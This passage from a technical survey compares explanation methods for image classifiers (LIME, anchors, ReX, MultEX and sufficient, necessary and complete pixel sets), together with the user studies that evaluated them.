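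| --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt | 5–9% | 88–89% |
| EVA, a large vision transformer | 6–7% | 89% |
| ViT | 10–16% | 87–90% |
| ResNet152 | 14–15% | 83–84% |
| Inception | 24–25% | 80–84% |

The differences in set size between architectures are statistically significant, and so are those between networks of the same architecture, except among the Inception networks. Architecture alone therefore predicts set size poorly. ResNet152 needed about 14% of the picture here, while ResNet50 needed 3.3% in the comparison with LIME, although the two studies also used different photographs and trained versions.

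A small set could mean that a network relies on too little evidence, and the paper suggests that the large ConvNeXt and EVA networks may be overfitted, or too closely tuned to their training pictures. But almost every masked copy that ReX submits is unlike anything in the training data. Inception may need a quarter of the picture because masking disrupts its classification, rather than because it uses more of an ordinary photograph. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because every network received the same kind of masking.

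The sets also lie in different places. The average DICE score between the most accurate networks of each architecture ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, even though ReX began with the same random divisions for each. On a photograph of a seashell, four networks' sets clustered around the upper part of the shell, while ResNet152's set was somewhere else entirely. Trędowicz and colleagues, who have no connection with ReX, used their gradient-based search on a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt network, and also report that different architectures often rely on different sufficient regions.

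Sufficient sets were about 2.6 percentage points larger for misclassified photographs than for correctly classified ones, after allowing for differences between networks. The paper suggests comparing the size of a new picture's set with the sizes the same network produced for earlier right and wrong answers. Such a small average difference could give only weak evidence that any one picture was misclassified.

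## What positively relevant pixels tell a user and what they omit

Regions to which LIME gives clearly positive weights raised the network's score on average over the masked copies of the image. If LIME marks most of a dog, a user will probably conclude that the network relied on the dog, which is partly right. The user will probably also conclude that the network recognises dogs much as people do, but LIME's picture does not contain the evidence needed to support this.

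*Harnessing infrared thermography and multi-convolutional neural networks for early breast cancer detection* reports that LIME highlighted local hot spots in heat images of abnormal breasts, especially around the nipple. Tumours can raise the local temperature, so the paper concludes that the networks had reliably found clinically significant patterns. The highlighting supports the claim that those areas raised the score, but it doesn't show whether the networks responded to the heat itself or to something else in the same place.

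### What a user gains

LIME's picture is most informative when it marks something the user did not expect. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad wolf-or-husky classifier. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple model on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 more photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

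The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. The classifier was right about eight, but it called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

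After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 of the 27 to 3, and the number who named snow rose from 12 to 25. The 12 who named it at first had other guesses too, and afterwards almost everyone was much more certain. Since 3 and 25 add up to more than 27, at least one student named snow and still trusted the classifier.

Besides having a small sample and a planted fault, the study had no comparison group that looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The students also never saw a good classifier, so the study can't show whether LIME helped them tell good classifiers from bad ones or just made them more suspicious. Snow is also easy to spot because it fills large regions, whereas LIME often failed to mark the printed codes that Telnoff and colleagues studied when it used colour-based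 regions.

Tests on text support the claim that LIME finds what a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two kinds of simple classifier on product reviews, limiting each to ten words per review so that they knew which words it used. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

LIME can also help users compare models. *Transparency and Trust in Human-AI-Interaction* (Meske and Bunde, 2020) compares two networks that detect malaria in images of blood cells, one about 96% accurate and the other about 70%. LIME mostly marked conspicuous spots in the cells for the better network, but it often marked irrelevant areas for the weaker one, even when that network's answer was right.

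Meske and Bunde also report that LIME often marked the black borders around the cells, which they interpret as undesirable behaviour by the networks. There is reason to doubt this interpretation, because LIME's default fill replaces a purely black patch with black, so hiding the patch cannot change the score. Either the marked patches also contained part of a cell, they got positive weights by chance, or Meske and Bunde used a different fill.

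### Required or replaceable

Even when a model relied on two marked regions, LIME's picture does not show whether the model needed both. Three possible classifiers for an image with two regions illustrate this.

| Visible regions | Score if both are needed | Score if either is enough | Score if each adds half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

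In the wide-kernel limit that Garreau and Mardaoui derived, a region's weight is the mean score with the region visible minus the mean score with it hidden:

- both needed: 0.5 − 0 = 0.5
- either enough: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- each adds half: 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

All three classifiers give both regions a weight of 0.5, so LIME draws the same picture for each. The fitted formulas differ only in the constant at the front, called the intercept:

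- both needed: −0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂
- either enough: 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂
- each adds half: 0 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂.

LIME's picture does not show the intercept. The fit score R² is 0.67 for the "both" classifier and the "either" classifier, so it doesn't distinguish them. It is 1 for the additive classifier, which the formula matches exactly.

The default kernel hardly changes this. In a photograph with 60 regions, the two regions' weights become about 0.51 when both are needed and 0.49 when either is enough. Sampling noise from a run of 1,000 copies could easily hide that difference.

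LIME's highlighting alone doesn't show whether a network needs all the marked regions or just one of them, so a user can't tell which errors to expect. Suppose LIME marks both a tumour and a hospital's printed label on a scan. If the network needs both, it will miss the same tumour on a scan without the label. If either is enough, it will report a tumour on a healthy scan that carries the label.

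The LIME library returns the surrogate's prediction for the intact picture, which in this example is 0.75 if both regions are needed and 1.25 if either is enough. With a real photograph, dozens of other regions also affect this number and the intercept, so neither is a reliable guide. A simpler test is to hide one of the two regions and run the classifier again. The score falls to 0 if both are needed, stays at 1 if either is enough, and falls to 0.5 if each adds half.

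### How many marked regions are enough

Luss and Dhurandhar tested whether the marked regions are enough together for a network to classify an image the same way. They used 95 photographs of celebrities and a network that sorts faces into eight classes by sex, age and whether the person is smiling. They fitted LIME's linear model with a form of regression that drops weak regions, varied how many it dropped, and gave the network only the regions that remained.

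| Average number of regions kept | Photographs that kept their class |
| --- | --- |
| 162 | 52% |
| 68 | 48% |
| 21 | 38% |
| 6 | 27% |

Even 162 regions preserved the class in only about half of the photographs, and some of those matches were probably luck, since the network has to assign every masked picture to one of eight classes. This rate is much worse than the 68% to 79% that Knab and colleagues found on ImageNet photographs. Part of the gap may come from the altered fitting step, which can also select regions with negative weights. The problem was less severe for text. In the same test on news posts, 36 words preserved the class in 95% of posts, and four words did so in 64%.

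The size of a weight also does not show whether a region is sufficient on its own. In the two-region example, a region with a weight of 0.5 is sufficient alone in one classifier and has no effect alone in another.

### Evidence against the class

A picture of only the positive regions leaves out the regions that lowered the score. Suppose LIME marks three regions with a combined weight of 0.6 in each of two photographs. The remaining regions all have zero weight in the first photograph but a combined weight of −0.5 in the second. The two highlighted pictures could look equally convincing, although there was far more evidence against the second prediction.

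Ribeiro and colleagues' introductory example shows both sides of a model's flu prediction, with sneezing and a headache counting for it and the absence of fatigue counting against it. For images, however, they suggest highlighting only the positive regions, because these give an intuition for why the model would predict the class.

The library can also show negative regions. *Demystifying Deep Learning Decisions in Leukemia Diagnostics Using Explainable AI* presents blood-cell images in three ways: positive regions with everything else hidden, positive regions on the full image, and positive and negative regions in different colours. The paper describes red regions as contradicting the prediction or having less diagnostic relevance, which are different properties. A negative weight means the region lowered the score, while a weight near zero means it had little average effect.

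Marking more regions can also make an image harder to read. Meske and Bunde showed only the two most relevant regions, coloured green if they supported the predicted class and red if they counted against it, because showing more overloaded the image.

### Properties that belong to no region

Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME cannot use regions to explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The weights LIME gives to regions of such a photograph would depend on how it fills the patches it hides. By default, it replaces each one with a flat patch of sepia, so the photograph stays sepia and the score should barely change. All the weights would then be close to zero, but the library would still highlight up to five regions whose weights happened to be positive. With a grey fill, hiding a patch removes some of the sepia, and LIME might give small positive weights to patches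 all over the photograph. In both cases, a user would see highlighted objects and have no reason to think of the tone.

The same problem can arise with sharpness, lighting or the arrangement of parts. If a network's output depends on the eyes being above the mouth, LIME would mark both features without showing that their positions matter, because it can hide the eyes or the mouth but never swaps them.

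The highlighted image also doesn't show how well the linear surrogate fits the classifier, so the highlighting has equally crisp edges whether the fit is good or poor.

### Whether the network recognises the object as people do

Even if LIME's weights are accurate and the dog's face did raise the score, the network might have responded to the shape of the eyes, the texture of the fur or a patch of colour, and the weights don't show which. *SketchXplain* (2026) makes the general point that a user may know where to focus without understanding why that region is relevant.

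People tend to supply the missing reason themselves. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes how someone interprets a heatmap for a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. The viewer notices the most prominent red area, then combines it with what they know about heatmaps, the model and the subject. Someone who knows what a tench looks like can easily find a sensible reason for the red area, whether or not the network used that reason.

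*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) studies networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people, and notes that models with similar performance can produce different explanations. If two networks predict people's judgements equally well from different parts of an image, we cannot tell from their accuracy which parts people used.

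A better test is to predict how the network will classify a new picture. Someone who believes that a network recognises beagles the way people do should be able to say which changes to a picture would stop the network from labelling it "beagle".

### Anchors, a reply from LIME's inventors

Soon after inventing LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) that an interpretable model is one whose behaviour people can predict accurately. They proposed measuring how often people think they can predict the model, how often those predictions are right, and how much effort the predictions take.

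*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed a different kind of explanation, the *anchor*, which is a rule that keeps the prediction the same with high probability, however the rest of the input changes. In one of its text examples, the model almost always labels a review positive if it contains the words "not" and "bad". LIME might give "not" a positive weight in such a review, and a user could wrongly expect the word to be positive elsewhere too.

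For an image, the rule is a probabilistically sufficient set of regions. Its *precision* is the probability that the predicted class stays the same when those regions are visible, and its *coverage* is the probability that they are all visible in a randomly altered copy.

Ribeiro and colleagues require each rule to have a precision of at least 0.95. They use beam search with ten candidates at each step. The search estimates precision by sampling and focuses its queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart. Among the rules that meet the threshold, it chooses the one with the highest coverage.

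Anchors can separate the two classifiers that LIME could not. Suppose each region outside the rule is independently visible with probability 0.5. If the classifier needs both regions, keeping one gives a precision of only 0.5, so the anchor must contain both, and its coverage is 0.25. If either region is enough, an anchor with one region has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5.

Coverage is less useful for photographs than for text or tables. Anyone can check whether another review contains "not" and "bad", but the same patch of a dog will not occur in another photograph, so the coverage of an image anchor refers only to altered copies of the same image. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their image explanations give some insight but cannot support comparisons across images.

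"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" includes an image example that bears on whether networks recognise objects as people do. The paper explains why Inception-v3 classified a photograph as "beagle" by finding an anchor, which consisted of several parts of the dog. It superimposed other photographs on the rest of the image instead of filling it with a flat colour. With the anchor in place, the network gave "beagle" a probability above 90% even in composites where the dog was underwater, in the sky or had a human body, and it didn't need the legs to do so.

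LIME's highlighting on the same dog would probably have looked reassuring, but the anchor shows that the network needed much less of a normal dog than a user might assume. The composites don't prove that the network recognizes beagles differently from how people do, since a person who had to give a single label to a beagle's face on a human body might also choose "beagle".

Anchors can also be too specific to teach a user much. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of the 12 facts in his record. Ribeiro and colleagues say LIME may be preferable in such borderline cases because it can offer more insight, although users might apply its explanations too widely.

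### How well people predicted models with LIME and with anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME and anchors in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Two tasks used tables, one on income and one on whether released prisoners were rearrested. The other two used a system that answers questions about a picture, with one picture per task, and the explanations marked words in the question, not regions of the picture. The study therefore did not test image-region anchors or LIME's highlighted pixels.

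The students saw explanations of earlier predictions and then predicted the model's answers in new cases. They could say "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to answer only when very confident. The table gives results for no explanation, one LIME explanation and one anchor, in that order.

| Task | Cases answered | Correct when answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 80% / 89% / 43% | 55% / 68% / 100% |
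| Rearrest | 64% / 55% / 25% | 83% / 98% / 98% |
| Questions about picture 1 | 40% / 72% / 32% | 62% / 58% / 93% |
| Questions about picture 2 | 31% / 54% / 27% | 68% / 76% / 99% |

With an anchor, students were right at least 93% of the time when they answered, and they spent 4 to 14 seconds on each prediction. With LIME, they spent 9 to 28 seconds, and their accuracy varied widely. Compared with having no explanation, LIME made students much more willing to answer for the first picture but slightly less accurate.

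Students answered fewer cases with anchors, so they did not give more correct answers overall. Multiplying the two columns for the income task gives about 61% correct and 28% wrong with LIME, against 43% correct and none wrong with an anchor. The main benefit was that students knew when not to answer. This is valuable if mistakes have serious consequences, but less so if a user has to make a prediction every time.

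With a second explanation, accuracy on the income task rose to 90% for LIME and fell to 87% for anchors. On the rearrest task, it was 96% with anchors and 73% with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors. These results are encouraging for rules about words and recorded facts, but a rule that names patches of one photograph gives people much less to apply to another.

### Whether highlighting helps people judge images

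*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-image models. Methods that highlight influential areas of an image often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effects on decisions and on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer, were less clear. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or named concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and objective measures.

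Ud Din and colleagues call this body of evidence methodologically fragile. They excluded 90 papers at the full-text stage because no health professionals had evaluated the explanations.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested heatmaps on 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Participants looked for injuries or disease in X-rays of the arm and hand, first without help, then with a heatmap from an AI model, and finally with the model's diagnosis and confidence. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

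Feedback generally improved students' accuracy, but not when the model was wrong or when the X-ray showed an abnormality. The first exception is a serious limitation because users most need an explanation when the model is wrong. Students' trust also fell over the study, which seems reasonable given how many errors the model made. Everyone saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, which may have affected how much each kind of feedback seemed to help.

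People also have trouble judging whether highlighting is in the right place. *LLEXICORP* (2025) evaluated a system that explains image classifications with visual concepts and highlighted areas. Participants agreed in only 61% of responses that the highlighted area showed where the concept appeared. When they accepted both the visual pattern and its location, they called the explanation useful in 89% of responses. A misplaced or unclear highlight can therefore lead people to reject an explanation they would otherwise accept.

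Usefulness ratings are also limited, because a person can feel that they understand a model and still predict it badly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, asked 65 graduate students whether maps gave enough information to understand a model's decision and whether they trusted the classification. The paper calls the first rating "sufficiency", but it measures the viewer's impression and not whether the marked pixels are enough to preserve the model's classification.

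*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis, reports experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model's answers. Participants studied a few images with the model's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images. One task used husky and wolf photographs with a deliberately biased model. Some participants got a control map that marked visually striking areas without using any information about the classifier. They predicted the model's answers less well than people who got no explanation. Plausible but irrelevant highlighting can therefore make people worse at predicting a model.

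An earlier experiment by Luss and Dhurandhar compared LIME with sufficiency-based explanations on handwritten digits. Each of 37 participants, all with quantitative backgrounds, saw a digit and explanations from two networks that had classified it differently, one 99.9% accurate and the other 60.2%. For a digit that looked like a 6, participants might have to say which network had answered "6" and which "5".

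| Explanation | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| LIME's positively relevant pixels | 43.5% |
| One small sufficient picture (a pertinent positive) | 41.1% |
| A sequence of shrinking sufficient pictures | 58.9% |

Participants could also answer "cannot tell", and did so most often with LIME, so the scores are not directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing. Still, participants were about equally poor at identifying the right network from LIME's positive pixels and from a single sufficient picture. They did significantly better with the sequence, though it also gave them several pictures per network instead of one.

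## What minimal sufficient sets omit

A patch of a dog's face can be enough for a classifier to output "dog" even if the classifier also uses the rest of the animal. The toy dog classifier's smallest sufficient set is the head, but it still outputs "dog" from the body and legs if something hides the head. The sufficiency test masks everything outside the set, so it doesn't show how those pixels affect the output when they are visible.

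### Several sufficient sets in one picture

In the paper on ReX, Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a starfish whose responsibility map has four separate peaks. They extracted a sufficient set from each, so any one of four patches is enough for the classifier to answer "starfish". A user who saw only one patch would not know about the other three. The map for a photograph of a bison has a single peak. Because of this difference, the score on a deletion curve averages 32% of its original value for the starfish but only 10% for the bison.

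*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) presents MultEX, a program that searches for such sets systematically. It starts from ReX's ranking and shows the classifier only the pixels inside a small, randomly placed circle. If the classifier doesn't return the original class, the circle grows and then moves towards higher-ranked pixels. Once the classifier returns that class, MultEX removes the pixels that aren't needed to produce it. Finally, it selects as many non-overlapping sets as it can. The table gives the results for ResNet50 on 3,923 ImageNet photographs.

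| Separate sets found | Class must rank first | Class must rank first with at least 90% of its original score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 52% |
| 2 | 18% | 31% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% |
| 4 | 25% | 3% |
| 5 or more | 22% | 1% |

More than 90% of the photographs had at least two separate sufficient sets. The true numbers may be higher, because the search is not exhaustive and leaves out overlapping sets.

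In theory, an image can have a very large number of minimal sufficient sets. No minimal sufficient set can contain another, so by Sperner's theorem an image with 20 regions can have at most 184,756 of them. A classifier that answers "green" when at least half the regions are green reaches this limit on an entirely green image, because every set of ten regions is sufficient and no smaller set is.

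A second or third sufficient set can reveal a fault that the first does not show. ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tennis player as "tennis racket", and MultEX found two sufficient sets that overlapped the racket, each scoring about 0.23, and another on the player's shorts that scored 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the racket sets would have no reason to suspect that the network might also give this label to a photograph of a player without a racket.

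Some images have only one minimal sufficient set. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, which also used ReX, reports that multiple explanations did not occur in its datasets.

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and larger study, divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept 90% of a VGG network's score. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough, about a fifth of the picture. The widest search found an average of 1.9 separate sets per image, or 4.5 if two sets could share a patch. However, the paper also reports that 79% of images had only one separate set, which is incompatible with an average of 1.9.

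Chockler and colleagues ran the same search on ResNet50 and found only one set in 70% of photographs. So at the 90% threshold, between a fifth and a half of photographs seem to have more than one separate set, depending on the network and the search.

### Showing people more than one set

Shitole and colleagues also tested whether seeing several sets helps people. They drew a diagram, the structured attention graph, with up to three sufficient sets at the top. Below each set, the graph shows what is left after removing one patch, then another, with the network's score each time.

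Sixty engineering students saw a photograph and two copies with different parts hidden, and had to choose the copy that would score higher for the original class. Each student answered ten questions with one kind of explanation. Students with the graph averaged 8.6 correct answers, while those with heatmaps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS averaged 5.3 and 5.4, close to the five expected from guessing. A later summary, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers (2021)*, reports 57% accuracy without any explanation, so the heatmaps did not improve accuracy.

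Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graph. Those who saw only the sufficient sets, without the scores for smaller pieces, did significantly worse than those who saw the full graph. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing how the score fell as patches were hidden. The task also suited the graph, because the graph showed scores for partly hidden copies much like the ones in the questions and could highlight the patches they shared.

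### Enough for the class but not for the score

Even when an image has only one sufficient set, the classifier may use pixels outside it. In Kelly and Chockler's washbasin photograph, for example, those pixels raised the score from 0.04 to 0.6.

The MultEX results suggest that sets with much lower scores than the whole picture are common. When a set only had to keep the class in first place, the program found about 3.4 sets per photograph. Requiring 90% of the original score cut this to 1.7.

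### Sufficient pixels that look meaningless

The backward-selection algorithm described earlier masks pixels one at a time and then restores them until the score reaches a threshold, τ. Carter and colleagues call the restored pixels a *sufficient input subset*.

The algorithm can then mask the subset it has found and run again on the remaining pixels, stopping when they can no longer reach τ. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks? (2022)* sets out the conditions for the resulting collection:

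- each subset reaches τ on its own
- no smaller part of a subset reaches τ
- the pixels outside all the subsets do not reach τ together.

Suppose the algorithm masks the toy dog's background, legs, body and head, in that order. It restores the head first, and the score returns to 1, so {head} is the first subset. With the head masked, a second run finds {body, legs}. The remaining background scores 0, so the search stops.

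The order depends on how the program breaks ties. Masking any one region of the complete picture leaves the score at 1, so a program that masked the head first would find {body, legs} first. The collection can also miss sets that overlap one already found. If a classifier needs region A together with either B or C, the search might find {A, B} and then stop, because C alone is not enough.

The same four researchers later applied the algorithm to three kinds of image network in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020). The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. Pixel subsets that scored at least 0.99 covered less than 5% of the picture on average and looked like scattered dots. The researchers call this *overinterpretation*, meaning that pixels with no evident meaning to people serve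 as strong evidence for a network's classification.

In every training and test picture, they then kept only the 5% of pixels that backward selection had masked last, about 51 of 1,024, and replaced the rest with the average colour. They tested the original networks on these pictures and also trained new networks on them alone. For comparison, they trained other networks on pictures that kept a random 5% of pixels.

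| Network | Trained and tested on whole pictures | Trained on whole pictures, tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Keeping only the 5% of each image's pixels chosen by backward selection made almost no difference to the classifiers' accuracy. Four people classified 100 of these sparse images and got 19.2% right on average, compared with about 94% for people shown full CIFAR-10 images.

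Because backward selection is far too slow for ImageNet photographs, Carter and colleagues used gradients to choose which pixels to mask, 100 at a time. Inception-v3 needed an average of 9% of the picture to reach a score of 0.9, and these pixels were often near the border. In one photograph of a pizza, they were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in a photograph of a traffic light, they were in the sky. Networks trained and tested on the top 10% of pixels reached an accuracy of 71.4%, compared with about 77% for the standard network on whole photographs.

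### A faulty model, a pattern in the data or an effect of masking

Carter and colleagues argue that the dots are real statistical patterns in the datasets, because new networks trained on them can classify new pictures. They also checked whether inflated scores explained the subsets' small size. Correcting the scores to match the networks' actual accuracy made the subsets only slightly larger.

Their own results give a reason to doubt part of this argument. The network that selected the pixels had seen the whole picture, so its selection could reveal its prediction. For example, if it always kept pixels in the top left corner of pictures it classified as cats, a second network could learn to predict "cat" from the position of those pixels. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted class, so the selection could not reveal the correct answer where the first network was wrong,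 but it could still reveal that network's prediction.

The new networks' accuracy seems to follow that of the network that chose the pixels. ResNet20 networks averaged 92.5% after training on whole pictures, but 94.9% when trained and tested on pixels selected by a ResNet18, which itself scored 94.8% on those pixels. A ResNet20 is unlikely to learn more about photographs from 51 pixels than from all 1,024, so the selected pixels probably carried the ResNet18's answer. Randomly selected pixels cannot carry an answer in this way, and accuracy with them was about 50%, five times better than guessing. A few scattered pixels therefore do contain real information about the class, but much less than one would infer from the 95% accuracy.

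Masking itself probably explains some of the effect. Networks trained on whole pictures did no better than chance when they were given a random 5% of pixels, but backward selection searches for the unusual subsets they can still classify. These subsets also depend heavily on the particular network. A second ResNet18, trained separately on the same data, correctly classified only 25.8% of the sparse pictures made from pixels selected using the first. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that networks can learn many different patterns from the same dataset, but it could also mean that each network responds to nearly blank pictures in its own odd way.

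Randomly blanking a fifth of the pixels during training and testing made the sufficient subsets larger. Accuracy rose by five to six percentage points on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, and fell by one to three points on ordinary images. This could be because the networks got used to missing pixels or, as Carter and colleagues suggest, because the blanking disrupted misleading patterns.

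The size of a subset does not reliably indicate that a picture was misclassified. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets in misclassified pictures than in correctly classified ones, while the comparison of 15 networks with ReX found larger ones. To count a subset as sufficient, Carter and colleagues required a fixed high score, whereas ReX only required the class to rank first.

A sufficient set that looks meaningless proves that the network confidently classifies a nearly blank picture, but not that it classifies ordinary photographs in the same way. If the sky alone is enough for "traffic light", a user has good reason to be suspicious, but should also hide the sky in the original photograph, or place the traffic light in front of a wall, and see whether the answer changes.

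### Too few pixels to judge a model

Luss and Dhurandhar object that small sufficient sets are too sparse to judge a model by. The clearest case for this objection comes from a network that sorts online posts by topic. The network wrongly labelled a post about a relaxation machine as about cars. A method that deletes words for as long as the label stays the same deleted every word, because the network also labels an empty post "cars". The empty set is a correct minimal sufficient set, but it doesn't help anyone understand the mistake.

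Their remedy, the sequence of shrinking explanations described earlier, is more informative. For the same post, the fourth explanation kept words such as "bought", "new" and "use", which suggests that the network associated buying and selling with cars.

For a greyscale picture, each step starts from the previous picture p and looks for a new one, q, that minimises

c × gap(q) + β × Σ|qᵢ| + η × Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)².

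The first two terms are the same as for pertinent positives, but β can change between steps to make the pictures steadily sparser. The sum weighted by η keeps each picture close to the one before it. No pixel may be brighter in q than in p, so a feature that has disappeared cannot return.

Running the pertinent-positive method at several settings doesn't produce such a sequence. On 95 photographs of celebrities, only 48% to 62% of the regions chosen at one setting had also been chosen at the previous setting. Luss and Dhurandhar's sequence shrank from an average of 149 regions to 69, 28 and then 24.

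In the study with handwritten digits, participants did better with the sequence than with LIME or a single pertinent positive. Afterwards, 40.5% of them called the sequence the most useful explanation, and only this group did particularly well with it. The overall success rate of 58.9% was modest for telling apart two very unequal networks.

### Necessary and complete sets

A user can test whether the rest of the picture is also enough for the class by masking the set and leaving everything else visible. Kelly and Chockler call a set *necessary* if masking it changes the class and masking any smaller part of it does not. A *complete* set is enough for the class on its own, changes the class when masked, and contains no smaller set that does both.

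| Set in the toy dog picture | Answer with only this set visible | Answer with only this set hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {head} | dog | dog |
| {body, legs} | dog | dog |
| {head, body} | dog | not dog |
| {head, legs} | dog | not dog |

Neither of the two minimal sufficient sets is necessary, because hiding one leaves the other visible. The necessary sets are {head, body} and {head, legs}, which in this example are also the complete sets. Necessary and complete sets can differ. If a classifier needs both A and B, hiding either one changes the answer, so {A} and {B} are each necessary, but only {A, B} is complete.

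Calling the set {head, body} "necessary" can be misleading. The classifier can recognise the dog with either part missing, but not with both missing.

Kelly and Chockler find approximate complete sets using two copies of the image, one blank and one intact. They take pixels in order of responsibility, uncovering each one in the blank copy and masking it in the intact copy. They stop when the classifier assigns the original class to the first copy but not to the second.

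With the complete set for "washbasin" masked, ResNet50 classified the rest of the photograph as "toilet seat". In a photograph of a colobus monkey, it classified the rest as "guenon", another kind of monkey. Kelly and Chockler infer that the network used the muzzle, which was in the complete set, to tell the two kinds apart.

If a set is complete, the rest of the image would not have been enough for the classifier to assign the class, at least with the chosen baseline.

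### How sufficient and necessary sets are related

If we know all the minimal sufficient sets, we can often work out the necessary sets without more queries. To remove the class, a mask has to hide at least one member of each sufficient set. The hidden parts then form a *hitting set*, which is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection. The toy dog's sufficient sets are {head} and {body, legs}, so a hitting set must include the head and either the body or the legs. The two necessary sets are therefore {head, body} and {head, legs}.

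The same calculation works in reverse. The minimal sets that share a member with both {head, body} and {head, legs} are {head} and {body, legs}. This relationship is called *duality*. In the starfish photograph, a necessary set would therefore have to include pixels from all four patches.

Duality holds if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that once it recognizes the class, uncovering more of the picture never changes its answer. Suppose a sufficient set and a necessary set shared no pixels. Masking the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set visible, so a monotonic classifier would keep its answer. But masking a necessary set changes the answer by definition, so the two sets must share at least one pixel.

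Real image classifiers are generally not monotonic, as the ladybug photograph showed. For example, a classifier might predict a class when only region A of a picture is visible and when regions A, B and C are all visible, but not when only A and C are visible. Then {A} is sufficient and {B} is necessary, but the two sets share no regions, and a user who knows one cannot deduce the other.

The relationship does hold for any classifier if we use abductive explanations, which guarantee the class whatever the other pixels are. Bassan and Katz pair them with *contrastive examples*, which are sets of pixels whose values can be changed to alter the class. The minimal sets of each kind are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the other kind.

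Kelly and Chockler also state that a sufficient set tested on several backgrounds must share a pixel with every necessary set. Their proof requires the tests to include the picture in which only the necessary set is masked, so testing the sufficient set on black, grey and white backgrounds would not be enough.

### Matching the original score

A complete set can still have a very different score from the whole picture. Kelly and Chockler let the user narrow this gap by requiring a minimum share of the original score. If the user chooses a half, a sufficient set for the washbasin has to score at least 0.3.

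They also look for sets that match the original score exactly (to four decimal places). They start from a complete set and add pixels, called *adjustment pixels*, until the scores agree. If the complete set scores too low, they add the highest-ranked remaining pixels first. If it scores too high, they add the lowest-ranked first.

The washbasin's complete set scored 0.757, above the 0.6 for the whole photograph. Adding the adjustment pixels lowered the score to 0.6, and the final set covered 82% of the picture. Yet the network classified the adjustment pixels alone as "washbasin". A group of pixels can thus be enough for a class on its own and still lower that class's score when combined with other pixels.

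In the comparison of rankings, sets that are complete and match the original score took up just over half of the picture with either ReX or LIME, and about 59% with Grad-CAM. ReX's much smaller sufficient sets are therefore not evidence that the network uses only 4% of the picture.

The larger figures also do not show that networks use about half of each picture, because the method adds pixels in a fixed order without checking whether each one is needed. The score can rise and fall as it adds them, so a set may reach exactly 0.6 because two opposing effects cancel at that point, even though some of the masked pixels would still change the score.

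## What explanations of alternative classes add

For the guitar photograph in the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues explained the top three classes: "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). For each class, they fitted a separate surrogate to the score and drew a picture.

"Labrador" lost by only 0.11, and the regions marked for "electric guitar" give no hint of where the "Labrador" score came from.

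Ribeiro and colleagues concluded from the "electric guitar" picture that the fretboard caused the mistake. That picture alone is weak evidence, because acoustic guitars have fretboards too. The fretboard raised the score for "electric guitar", but it may have raised the score for "acoustic guitar" just as much. To tell whether it caused the mistake, we would need its weights for both classes, which the paper doesn't give.

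### Three requests

A user who names an alternative class may want to know any of these:

- what in the picture supports "acoustic guitar"
- why the network scored "electric guitar" above "acoustic guitar"
- what change to the picture would make the network answer "acoustic guitar".

LIME can show which parts of an image support an alternative class by fitting its surrogate to that class's score. A *class-difference explanation* shows why one class scored higher than another. A *counterfactual* shows what change would produce the other class by giving an altered image that the classifier assigns to it.

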